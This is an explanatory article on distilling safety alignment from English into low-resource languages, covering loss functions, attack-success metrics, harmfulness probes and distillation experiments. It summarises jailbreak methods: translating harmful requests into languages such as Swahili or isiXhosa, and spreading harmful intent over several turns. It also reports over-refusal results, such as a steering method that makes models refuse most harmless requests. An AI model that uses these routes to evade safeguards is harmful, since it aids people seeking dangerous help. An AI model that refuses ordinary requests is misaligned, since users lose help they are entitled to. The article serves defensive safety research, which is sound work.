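# What to Copy When Transferring Alignment from a Strong Domain to a Weak One

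## Strong and weak domains, and the four things that can be copied

Alignment is the part of a language model's training that makes the model behave as its developers intend, for example by answering ordinary questions, following instructions and refusing to help with serious harm. Developers do most of this training on short English conversations between a user and an assistant. The model can usually also read Swahili, interpret photographs, work through long documents and operate software, but its good behaviour in English chat may not extend to all of these. A *strong domain* is an area where the model already behaves as intended, and a *weak domain* is one where it does not and to which someone wants to transfer that behaviour.

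The problem is clearest across languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in four languages how to hide self-harm from other people. The model's safeguards held in English and Chinese, but its answers tended to be unsafe in Thai and Swahili. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the order of training, since a model first learns many languages from web text and then gets safety training mostly in English.

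*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured the gap on a larger scale, with 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refused 92.7% of them in English and 38.6% in Swahili. It refused almost no harmless requests in either language (0.4% and 0.8%), so the gap is a specific failure to refuse harmful requests rather than general confusion about what to refuse. The gap varies widely between models. From English to Swahili, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 97.9% to 86.2% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 89.5% to 22.9% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Swahili counts as a *low-resource* language because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most training data, while *high-resource* languages such as English each make up more than 1%.

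*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone no longer got harmful requests past the safeguards of the models it tested, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Conversations that spread the harmful intent over several turns still did. Part of the apparent safety against translation came from bad machine translation, since using human translators raised the success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30%.

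The same worry applies to other pairs of domains. A model may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in an image. It may follow an instruction for two pages but stop following it somewhere in two hundred. It may decline to explain a fraud in a chat but carry out the steps of one when it acts as an agent with a browser and an email account.

### Teacher and student

The most direct way to improve a model in a weak domain is to write thousands of good answers in that domain and train on them. For Swahili that is expensive, and machine-translated answers are noisy. The alternative is to take the training signal from the strong domain. The model that supplies the signal is the *teacher*, and the model being trained is the *student*.

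The terms come from knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing a large model into a small one. *Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) traces the technique to Bucilua and others (2006) and credits Hinton and others (2015) with popularizing it.

Sometimes the teacher is a different model. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller open models on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The team could copy only the text of the replies, because OpenAI did not give outsiders the probabilities behind them.

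The teacher can also be the same model as the student, but with more context. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) start both from the same weights. The student gets only a harmful question in the weak language. The teacher gets that question, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the weak language. The English context brings out a refusal that the weak-language question alone often does not, and the student learns to behave as if it had read the English too. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this only works if the model already has strong safeguards in English.

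### The four targets

Gou and colleagues sort what a student can take from a teacher into responses, internal features, and relations between examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division. For alignment, it helps to split responses into finished text and the probabilities behind it, and to add the margin, a quantity from preference training. Relations, such as the distance between two examples, are a variation on these targets with their own methods. Below, $x$ is the prompt, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities the teacher and student assign.

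Copying *outputs* means that the teacher writes an answer $y$ and the student learns to reproduce it token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It falls as the student gives more probability to each token that the teacher wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers uses the same formula.

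Copying *token distributions* goes a step further back. Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The student can match that whole list. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here for one position in the text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_a p_T(a)\,\log\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}$$

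The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two lists agree. The order of the arguments matters because, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this "forward" version penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. The "reverse" version swaps the two models and penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Some papers refer to cross-entropy here as well. This makes no practical difference because, as Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution equals the forward KL plus a term that the student cannot change.

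A *preference margin* needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a dispreferred one $y^-$. The margin $m$ is how much more the model favours the better answer, and the loss is the squared difference between the two models' margins:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = (m_S - m_T)^2, \qquad m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, train with a version of this loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the answer and rescales the student's margin by a constant. By their measure Llama-3.1-8B had a margin of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In other words, in Swahili the model gave the safe and the unsafe answer about the same probability per token. (The better-known DPO, direct preference optimisation, also works on the margin, but pushes it upwards without a teacher's value to aim at.)

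Last come *representations*. At each layer a model computes a vector for each token, its hidden state $h$, and the student can match the teacher's vector directly:

$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \lVert h_S - h_T \rVert^2$$

Researchers usually take the vector of the prompt's last token, which can draw on the whole request. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) takes it from middle and late layers, where safety-related features stand out most. As an alternative to squared distance, *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the vectors of all translations of a prompt to point in the same direction, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

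These targets differ in how much the two sides must have in common. Outputs and token distributions must already be in the weak language, since a student that copied English tokens would learn to answer Swahili questions in English. The teacher of Qin and colleagues therefore reasons in English and then switches to the weak language. A margin is a single number, so Zhao and colleagues can compare the margin of an English pair with that of its Swahili translation, even if the two share no tokens. Hidden states can also be compared across languages, but if two models have vectors of different sizes, an extra layer must convert one into the other.

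### One example under all four losses

This example uses an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens: *No*, *Sure* and *blah*. Every answer is one token long. The prompt is a harmful request, so *No* is the preferred answer, *Sure* is the dispreferred one, and *blah* stands for nonsense. The hidden state has two coordinates, which are the logits of *No* and *Sure*. The logit of *blah* is always 0.

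The teacher reads the request in English. Its hidden state is (2.08, 0), which softmax turns into 80% *No*, 10% *Sure* and 10% *blah*. The student reads the request in Swahili, has the hidden state (0, 1.10), and so gives 20% *No*, 60% *Sure* and 20% *blah*. With natural logarithms, the four losses are:

- Outputs: the teacher's most likely answer is *No*, so the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61.
- Token distributions: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 1.11 − 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.86.
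- Margins: the teacher's is ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and the student's is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. The squared difference is 10.1.
- Hidden states: (0 − 2.08)² + (1.10 − 0)² = 5.5.

The reverse KL would be 0.94. The student should switch from answering *Sure* to answering *No*. The largest term of the reverse KL comes from *Sure*, while the largest term of the forward KL comes from *No*.

The four losses have different scales, so comparing the sizes of their values is not very informative. It is more useful to compare which students would have a low value on each loss. The table adds an exact copy of the teacher and three students that have gone wrong, or at least diverged from the teacher.

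| Student | *No* / *Sure* / *blah* | Outputs | Token distributions | Margins | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 60 / 20% | 1.61 | 0.86 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Exact copy | 80 / 10 / 10% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn refuser | 97 / 1.5 / 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Coin-flipper | 47 / 47 / 6% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Babbler | 8 / 1 / 91% | 2.53 | 1.85 | 0 | 40.7 |

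The output loss depends only on the probability of *No*. It gives the stubborn refuser a better score than an exact copy of the teacher, because the one-word answer *No* doesn't show the teacher's 20% doubt. A student at 80/20/0 and a student at 80/0/20 both score 0.22, even though the first complies with a fifth of harmful requests and the second answers a fifth of them with nonsense.

The margin loss gives the babbler a perfect score of zero, because the babbler prefers *No* to *Sure* by the same eight to one as the teacher and the formula does not include *blah*. The loss is also the same for the stubborn refuser and the coin-flipper, because the refuser's margin is 2.08 too large, the coin-flipper's is 2.08 too small, and squaring removes the sign.

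The hidden-state loss also gives those two students the same score. Their vectors, (4.16, 0) and (2.08, 2.08), are equally far from the teacher's, and plain distance does not depend on which direction changes the behaviour. The toy model makes this loss look better than it is, because the hidden state is directly below the output, so a perfect match guarantees the same answers. In a real model the matched vector often belongs to a middle layer, and the layers above it also use the other tokens' vectors, which can still differ.

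KL divergence is sensitive to every difference in next-token probabilities, so of the four it comes closest to copying behaviour in full. But it compares the teacher and student only at the positions used in training. These can come from text the teacher wrote (*off-policy* training) or text the student wrote (*on-policy* training). A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no guidance on how to recover from its own mistakes.

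### How studies count failures

Most studies of this kind of transfer report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model does not properly refuse. Another language model usually grades the answers. Deng and colleagues labeled an answer *safe* if it declined or contained nothing harmful, *unsafe* if it gave the harmful content, and *invalid* if it was off-topic or incoherent.

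Later teams disagree about the third bin, invalid answers. Zhao's team, and later Qin's, count them as successful attacks, while Zhang's team counts only unsafe answers. Zhang's and Qin's teams both tested the original Qwen3-8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages that Deng's team built, with GPT-4o as the judge. For Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together, Zhang's team reports an attack success rate of 8.0%. Qin's team reports rates that average 45.6% across the same three languages, with Swahili alone at 94.9%. Other settings may have differed too, but the counting rule probably explains most of the gap.

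After training, Qin and colleagues still found an ASR of 63.8% in Swahili for this model. Only 6.7 points were unsafe answers, and the other 57.1 were invalid. The model mostly failed to write sensible Swahili, so the total greatly overstates how often it helped with harmful requests. The babbler in the table is the extreme case, with an ASR of 92% by one rule and 1% by the other. Invalid answers do no direct harm, but they are useless to someone who needed a real reply, so the two figures are best kept separate.

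ASR also doesn't measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Aziz and colleagues therefore measure refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests and take the difference. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B barely distinguishes between the two, refusing 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. Judged on harmful requests alone, Yoruba would look like the best of the model's six low-resource languages.

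### Reach, side effects and inherited faults

A transfer can succeed in one respect and fail in another, and three questions need separate answers.

The behaviour can reach cases that the training did not cover. Qin and colleagues trained only on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but for Llama-3-8B, the ASR in Swahili also fell, from 69.5% to 4.1%.

Training on the weak domain often changes the strong one too, because the same weights produce both the English and the Swahili answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English, dropped from 70.4% to 62.6%. Zhao and colleagues guard against such changes by reusing the hidden-state formula from above to keep the model's English vectors close to those of a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before training.

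Transferring alignment from a strong domain may also transfer its faults. The teacher o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts, and training on its replies raised Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate from 5.0% to 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect three causes: the student magnified the teacher's weaknesses, it lost its earlier safety training, and the teacher's replies discussed the harmful topic at length before declining. Their main experiment does not separate the three.

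In the toy example, the fault is the 10% probability that the teacher gives to *Sure*. A student that copies only the teacher's most likely answer is never trained on *Sure*. If the developer samples the teacher's answers instead, about one training example in ten will be *Sure*. A student that matches the teacher's token distribution is trained to give *Sure* the same 10% probability.

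## First step: finding out what the weak domain lacks

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and still not refused. Both failures can produce the same answer, but they need different fixes. If the model already separates harmful from harmless Swahili requests internally, training only has to connect that difference to refusal. If it doesn't, training it to refuse more will probably make it refuse harmless requests too.

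A more basic fault is that the model may be too weak in Swahili to write any sensible answer. In Qin and colleagues' tests, for example, such invalid responses made up most of Qwen3-8B's Swahili ASR. Aziz and colleagues used a judge that counts garbled text as a failure to refuse, so their refusal rates don't separate this fault from the other two.

### How to measure recognition

"Recognition" has a narrow meaning here: the vectors that a model computes for harmful prompts differ in some consistent way from the vectors for harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues looked for such a difference by computing a *harmfulness direction*. They ran harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages through a model, recorded the hidden state $h$ of each prompt's last token at one layer, and averaged each group. The direction $v$ runs from the harmless average $\mu_N$ to the harmful average $\mu_H$,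 scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far a prompt's vector extends along that direction. To test whether the direction works in Swahili, one scores new Swahili prompts and checks whether the harmful ones score higher. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

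AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three harmful English prompts score 8, 9 and 10, three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the model refuses anything above 6. If every score drops by 4 in Swahili, the harmful prompts score 4, 5 and 6, the harmless ones −3, −2 and −1, and the AUROC is still 1. But the model now refuses nothing, and lowering the threshold to 2 would correct every mistake.

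A direction can predict harm without affecting what the model does. Researchers therefore also change the hidden states along the direction while the model writes. In the models Aziz and colleagues studied, weakening the direction lowered refusals and strengthening it raised them, so it plays a part in refusal.

The result also depends on which token is measured. A chat prompt ends with a few marker tokens that the software adds after the user's words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's words with the last marker token. At the user's last token, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last marker token, instructions clustered by the model's decision, so harmful instructions that it was about to accept lay among the other accepted ones. A measurement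 there may therefore pick up the decision to refuse rather than recognition of harm.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that two common ways of reading the vectors gave harmfulness directions 73° apart, even at a single layer. So scores from two languages are comparable only if the vectors are read the same way in both.

### Evidence that recognition survives translation

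In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages to build the PolyRefuse dataset. They computed a refusal direction in each language and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Weakening the English direction also reduced refusals in the other languages, so the languages share at least part of the refusal mechanism.

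Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in some languages to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their results only partly support this. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, distinct clusters. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Also, before computing the directions, they dropped the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. Parallel directions are therefore good evidence about prompts the model refuses, but much weaker evidence about harmful prompts it answers.

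Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to build their 23-language test set. On average, their three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, much as in the shifted-threshold example. Strengthening the direction restored many of the missing refusals, though low-resource languages needed more strengthening than high-resource ones.

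If the scores have mainly shifted, resetting the threshold should recover much of the lost behaviour. The team built a small classifier that reduces each hidden state to ten harmfulness coordinates, taken from the high-resource languages, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model writes, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal for prompts that the classifier labels harmful and removes it for the rest, without changing the model's weights. The table compares this method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust hidden states and were given the same examples. The figures are averages over three models and six low-resource languages, and selectivity is the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

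| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Threshold repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST raised both refusal rates by about the same amount, so selectivity stayed about the same. AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests. The threshold repair barely changed accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

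The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. With a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.1 to 75.6 for Gemma-2-9B, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the 64 target-language examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5.

The remaining failures also differed by model. For Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through. For Qwen, it had caught 68% of them, and a better threshold would not help with those because the model answered them even with the harmfulness signal strengthened.

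Human annotators checked 600 answers and agreed with the automatic judge on 92.5% of them. Most of the disagreements were over answers that only the judge had labeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than reported.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

All these results depend on what the harmful prompts are compared with. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and most of its harmful ones from collections such as AdvBench, which contains blunt demands for help with crimes and other harm. The two groups differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so a direction that only detected talk of weapons and hacking would separate them very well. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other sets of harmful prompts, one written partly by native speakers for Indonesian conditions, but they again used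 everyday instructions for the harmless prompts.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, made the comparison harder by using *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). This test set has 250 harmless English questions that sound dangerous, for example because they use a homonym or a figure of speech, and 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones by minimal edits. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance, is harmless but sounds alarming because of the word "kill".

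Balani and Panda trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on English prompts only, and applied it unchanged to translations in nine languages. They did this once with AdvBench against Alpaca (easy) and once with the two halves of XSTest (hard). The table gives the AUROC for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
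|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy prompts, Swahili and Amharic do almost as well as English, as Aziz and colleagues also found. On the hard prompts, Swahili falls to 0.786, and Amharic falls to 0.561, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

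Bad translation could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely their character sequences matched the originals, using a metric called chrF that runs to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource level still correlated with the size of the fall after controlling for chrF (a partial correlation of about 0.70 for both models).

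Tokenisation is harder to rule out. Models split text in poorly covered languages into many small pieces, which may dilute the signal. Qwen needs about 1.1 tokens per English word for Mandarin and 8.2 for Telugu. After also correcting for this, the partial correlation with resource level drops to 0.28 for Qwen and 0.42 for Aya, neither statistically significant. Tokenisation does not explain everything, since Hindi loses far less than Amharic even though Qwen uses about as many tokens for both. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of resource level.

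The result casts serious doubt on the claim that recognition survives intact, but there are at least four reasons not to conclude that recognition is gone.

- chrF measures whole sentences, and in XSTest a single word often decides whether a question is harmful. If a translator renders "kill" in the computer question with a word for murder, the Swahili question may mean something else. Translating it back can restore the English "kill" and hide the mistake.
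- The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found that English probes separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones almost perfectly (0.996 to 0.999). So XSTest's harmless questions are not hard in themselves. They become hard next to harmful questions with similar wording.
- Balani and Panda read the last token of the whole chat prompt, which is where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the decision to refuse rather than the recognition of harm. Part of the fall may be the very failure to act that the probe was supposed to exclude.
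- A probe trained in English can only find what lies along the English direction. If Swahili prompts carry the same distinction in another direction, the probe will miss it.

Schwarz's main experiment, which used only English, makes the last point more plausible. He took probes trained on ordinary data and tested them on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in a similar form. Across five models, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For three of the models, he trained new probes with matched pairs, and these could distinguish the two kinds of request, so the models contained information that the original probes had not captured. Since the low scores occurred in English, a low score on matched pairs is not by itself a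 sign of a weak language, and any test of Swahili needs to be compared with the English result on the same pairs.

The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures, but allow that some languages may need new representations. Balani and Panda point out that even a weak signal can support a useful threshold, so the repair's success doesn't prove that the signal is intact. Most likely, models still register blatantly harmful requests in most of these languages, while finer distinctions get weaker, and perhaps vanish in Amharic.

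### Localised prompts and probes trained in the weak language

Machine-translated English requests may not be what people in Ghana or Ethiopia would actually ask. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and then rewrite each one with local phrasing and context. For each language they computed the displacement from harmless to harmful prompts, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of the English displacement $r_{en}$ it retained:

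$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en}^\top r_\ell}{r_{en}^\top r_{en}}$$

The share was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model, except Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The displacements for literal and localised prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more (1 means the same direction). By this measure, the change of language matters much more than the cultural rewording.

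Harmful and harmless prompts can be well separated even when the retained share is small. If harmful and harmless English prompts lie 10 units apart and their Swahili versions only 1 unit apart, the share is 10%. But if the scores within each Swahili group vary by only a tenth of a unit, the AUROC is still close to 1. The negative shares are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. In Llama, the share for Amharic was −7%, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. The studies used different prompts and possibly different layers, and it's not clear which difference is responsible.

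Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and acknowledge that tokenisation may distort it, especially in Amharic. They also looked at what the models wrote. Mistral, for instance, answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which is hard to explain by a failure to understand the language.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) supplies the other missing evidence, from probes trained in the weak languages themselves. It introduces a benchmark of 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar length and structure, and trains separate probes for each language. The probes' AUROC was 0.85 or higher in the three better-resourced tiers, which include Swahili, but approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of the harmful Swahili prompts. Taken at face value, these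 results mean that the models recognize harmful prompts in Swahili but rarely refuse them, and that they don't recognize harmful prompts in Yoruba and Zulu.

The twins are easier than XSTest, however. ChatGPT made them by swapping the harmful phrase for a benign one, so that a letter "inciting violence" became a letter "encouraging peace". A probe can tell those apart from the words alone. That would explain why the AUROC was already high in early layers, where a model has done little to combine words into a meaning.

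Ifebi and colleagues also report that the harmfulness directions of the lowest-resource languages are almost perpendicular to the English ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel directions. Wang and colleagues got their directions by subtracting averages, while Ifebi and colleagues used the weights of trained probes. With 770 prompts and vectors of about 4,000 numbers, many different probes fit the data equally well, so some of the angle that Ifebi and colleagues found may be noise.

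None of these studies combines everything that would settle the dispute: matched pairs that native speakers have checked, probes trained in both English and the weak language, and a reading at the end of the user's words.

### A procedure

Someone with a particular model and weak domain can run that combined test before the dispute is settled. The steps below use languages as the example.

1. **Check ordinary behaviour in both languages.** Ask harmless and harmful questions, and count refusals, usable answers and invalid answers separately. The strong language needs checking as well. AfriqueQwen, one of the models that Oppong and colleagues tested, often complied with harmful requests in English, so its English behaviour would be a poor thing to copy. The test should also include the ways people really type: Llama failed to refuse 97% of harmful Chinese prompts written in Latin letters in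 the tests by Ifebi and colleagues.
2. **Write matched pairs.** Each pair needs a harmful and a harmless request with the same topic, similar wording and a different purpose. Schwarz had language models draft them and reviewed every pair by hand. In the weak language, native speakers should write or correct both halves. It's worth keeping a set of everyday harmless prompts too, because a model that fails even on those has a much deeper problem.
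3. **Ask the model directly.** Zhao, Huang and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. This needs no access to hidden states, so it also works for models behind an API. A wrong answer in a weak language is ambiguous, though, since the model may have misunderstood the added question.
4. **Train two probes on the matched pairs, one in English and one in the weak language.** Both should read the last token of the user's words, and both halves of a pair should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Besides the AUROC, report how many harmful prompts the probe catches at a low rate of false alarms. Llorente-Saguer describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless ones.
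5. **Reset the threshold with a few dozen examples** and see how much selectivity returns. If the probe flags a prompt and the model still answers after the harmfulness signal has been strengthened, the fault lies further along, between recognition and the written answer.

| Result in the weak language | Likely fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Many invalid answers, even to harmless questions | Poor command of the language | Outputs, from a teacher that writes the language well |
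| The English probe separates matched pairs, but scores are lower | Recognition does not lead to refusal | A new threshold, or training on token distributions or preference margins |
| Only the probe trained in the weak language separates them | The distinction lies in a different direction from English | Representations, or relations between examples |
| Both probes separate everyday prompts, but neither separates matched pairs | Only coarse recognition | Representations, with matched pairs in the training data |

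The last column is an inference from how the losses work, since none of these studies trained a model on each target and compared the results. Token distributions and margins act directly on what the model writes, which is where the failure lies if a model recognises harm but still responds wrongly. Matching representations pulls the vector of a Swahili prompt towards that of its English translation. If the English vectors distinguish the two halves of a matched pair, the Swahili vectors can come to distinguish them too.

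This can have side effects. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found that in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features linked to safety overlap in direction with those that mark the prompt's language. Changing the safety features sometimes changed the language of the answer. In Gemma the two kinds were mostly separate, so the same diagnosis may call for more caution in Llama or Qwen than in Gemma.

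## Copying outputs

To copy outputs, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, translates any text that isn't already in the weak language, and fine-tunes the student on the result. *SODA* (2026) calls this sequence-level knowledge distillation and describes it as the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model that returns only text.

Translation can happen before or after the answers are written. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated a set of English prompts and answers into each target language and trained on all the versions together. One can instead translate only the prompts and let the teacher answer in the weak language. This keeps translation errors out of the answers, but the teacher must then write the weak language well and behave properly in it.

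### What a single answer leaves out

The training set usually contains only one of the many answers the teacher could have given to a prompt. If a developer sampled many answers to each prompt, the average output loss would approach the cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution, and copying outputs would amount to minimising the forward KL. One answer gives a very rough estimate of that cross-entropy. Suppose the teacher complies with a harmful request 3% of the time. A single sampled answer will be harmless 97% of the time, and even 20 sampled answers will all be harmless more than half the time (0.97²⁰ = 0.54). If the single sampled answer is harmful, the training set doesn't show that the teacher rarely answers that way.

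The loss also gives every token the same weight. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, point out that the first few tokens often reveal whether a model is refusing. But the first ten tokens of a 300-token answer supply only a thirtieth of the terms in the loss, and many of the other terms concern wording. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, measured a similar imbalance in web agents, models that operate a browser. They had a frontier model rewrite a small model's failed steps. The rewritten reasoning had up to ten times the *perplexity* of the small model's own text, so the small model gave it a much lower probability per token. The corrected actions differed far less and made up only a few percent of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore mostly have taught the small model to write like the frontier model.

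Even so, text may be all that a developer can get. Outsiders can't see the full token probabilities of models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Two models with different vocabularies also lack a shared list of tokens for comparing probabilities, but any model can train on text.

### The o1-mini experiment

Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure with o1-mini as the teacher. Their 28,190 prompts came from XSafety, a multilingual dataset, so they didn't need to translate anything. They trained the three students with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.5% of the parameters. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on MultiJail. Invalid answers don't count as unsafe.

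| Student | Before training | After training (main run) | Range of repeat runs | Mean of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.8–21.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.2–8.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.7–13.9% | 12.4% |

The teacher's unsafe rate was 3.1%, lower than any student's, yet all three students' rates rose in the main runs. Gemma's rate rose even in languages with plenty of training data, from 2.9% to 16.9% across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause. Rates also rose for larger students, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B and 0.9 points for Qwen3-14B.

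Llama-3-8B's rise was not statistically significant, and three of its four runs ended below the starting rate of unsafe answers. (The paper prints a mean of 12.73%, but the four rates it lists average 12.37%.) In those three runs, however, safe answers also fell from 77.3% to about 71%, because invalid answers rose from about 10% to about 17%. Counting only unsafe answers makes this loss of coherence look like an improvement.

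Only four of MultiJail's ten languages were in the training data. Of the other six, Zhang and colleagues looked most closely at Swahili and Javanese, where the students' results differed. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Training lowered that share by roughly ten points and raised the share of unsafe answers by about as much, so Qwen had learned to write more Swahili without learning to refuse in it. Llama's unsafe rate fell by about three points in both languages, and its invalid answers in Javanese halved, with mostly safe answers replacing them. A three-point drop is only about ten prompts per language, so it may be noise.

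### Why training on refusals made students less safe

Zhang and colleagues' three suspected causes are borderline answers, amplified weaknesses of the teacher, and forgetting.

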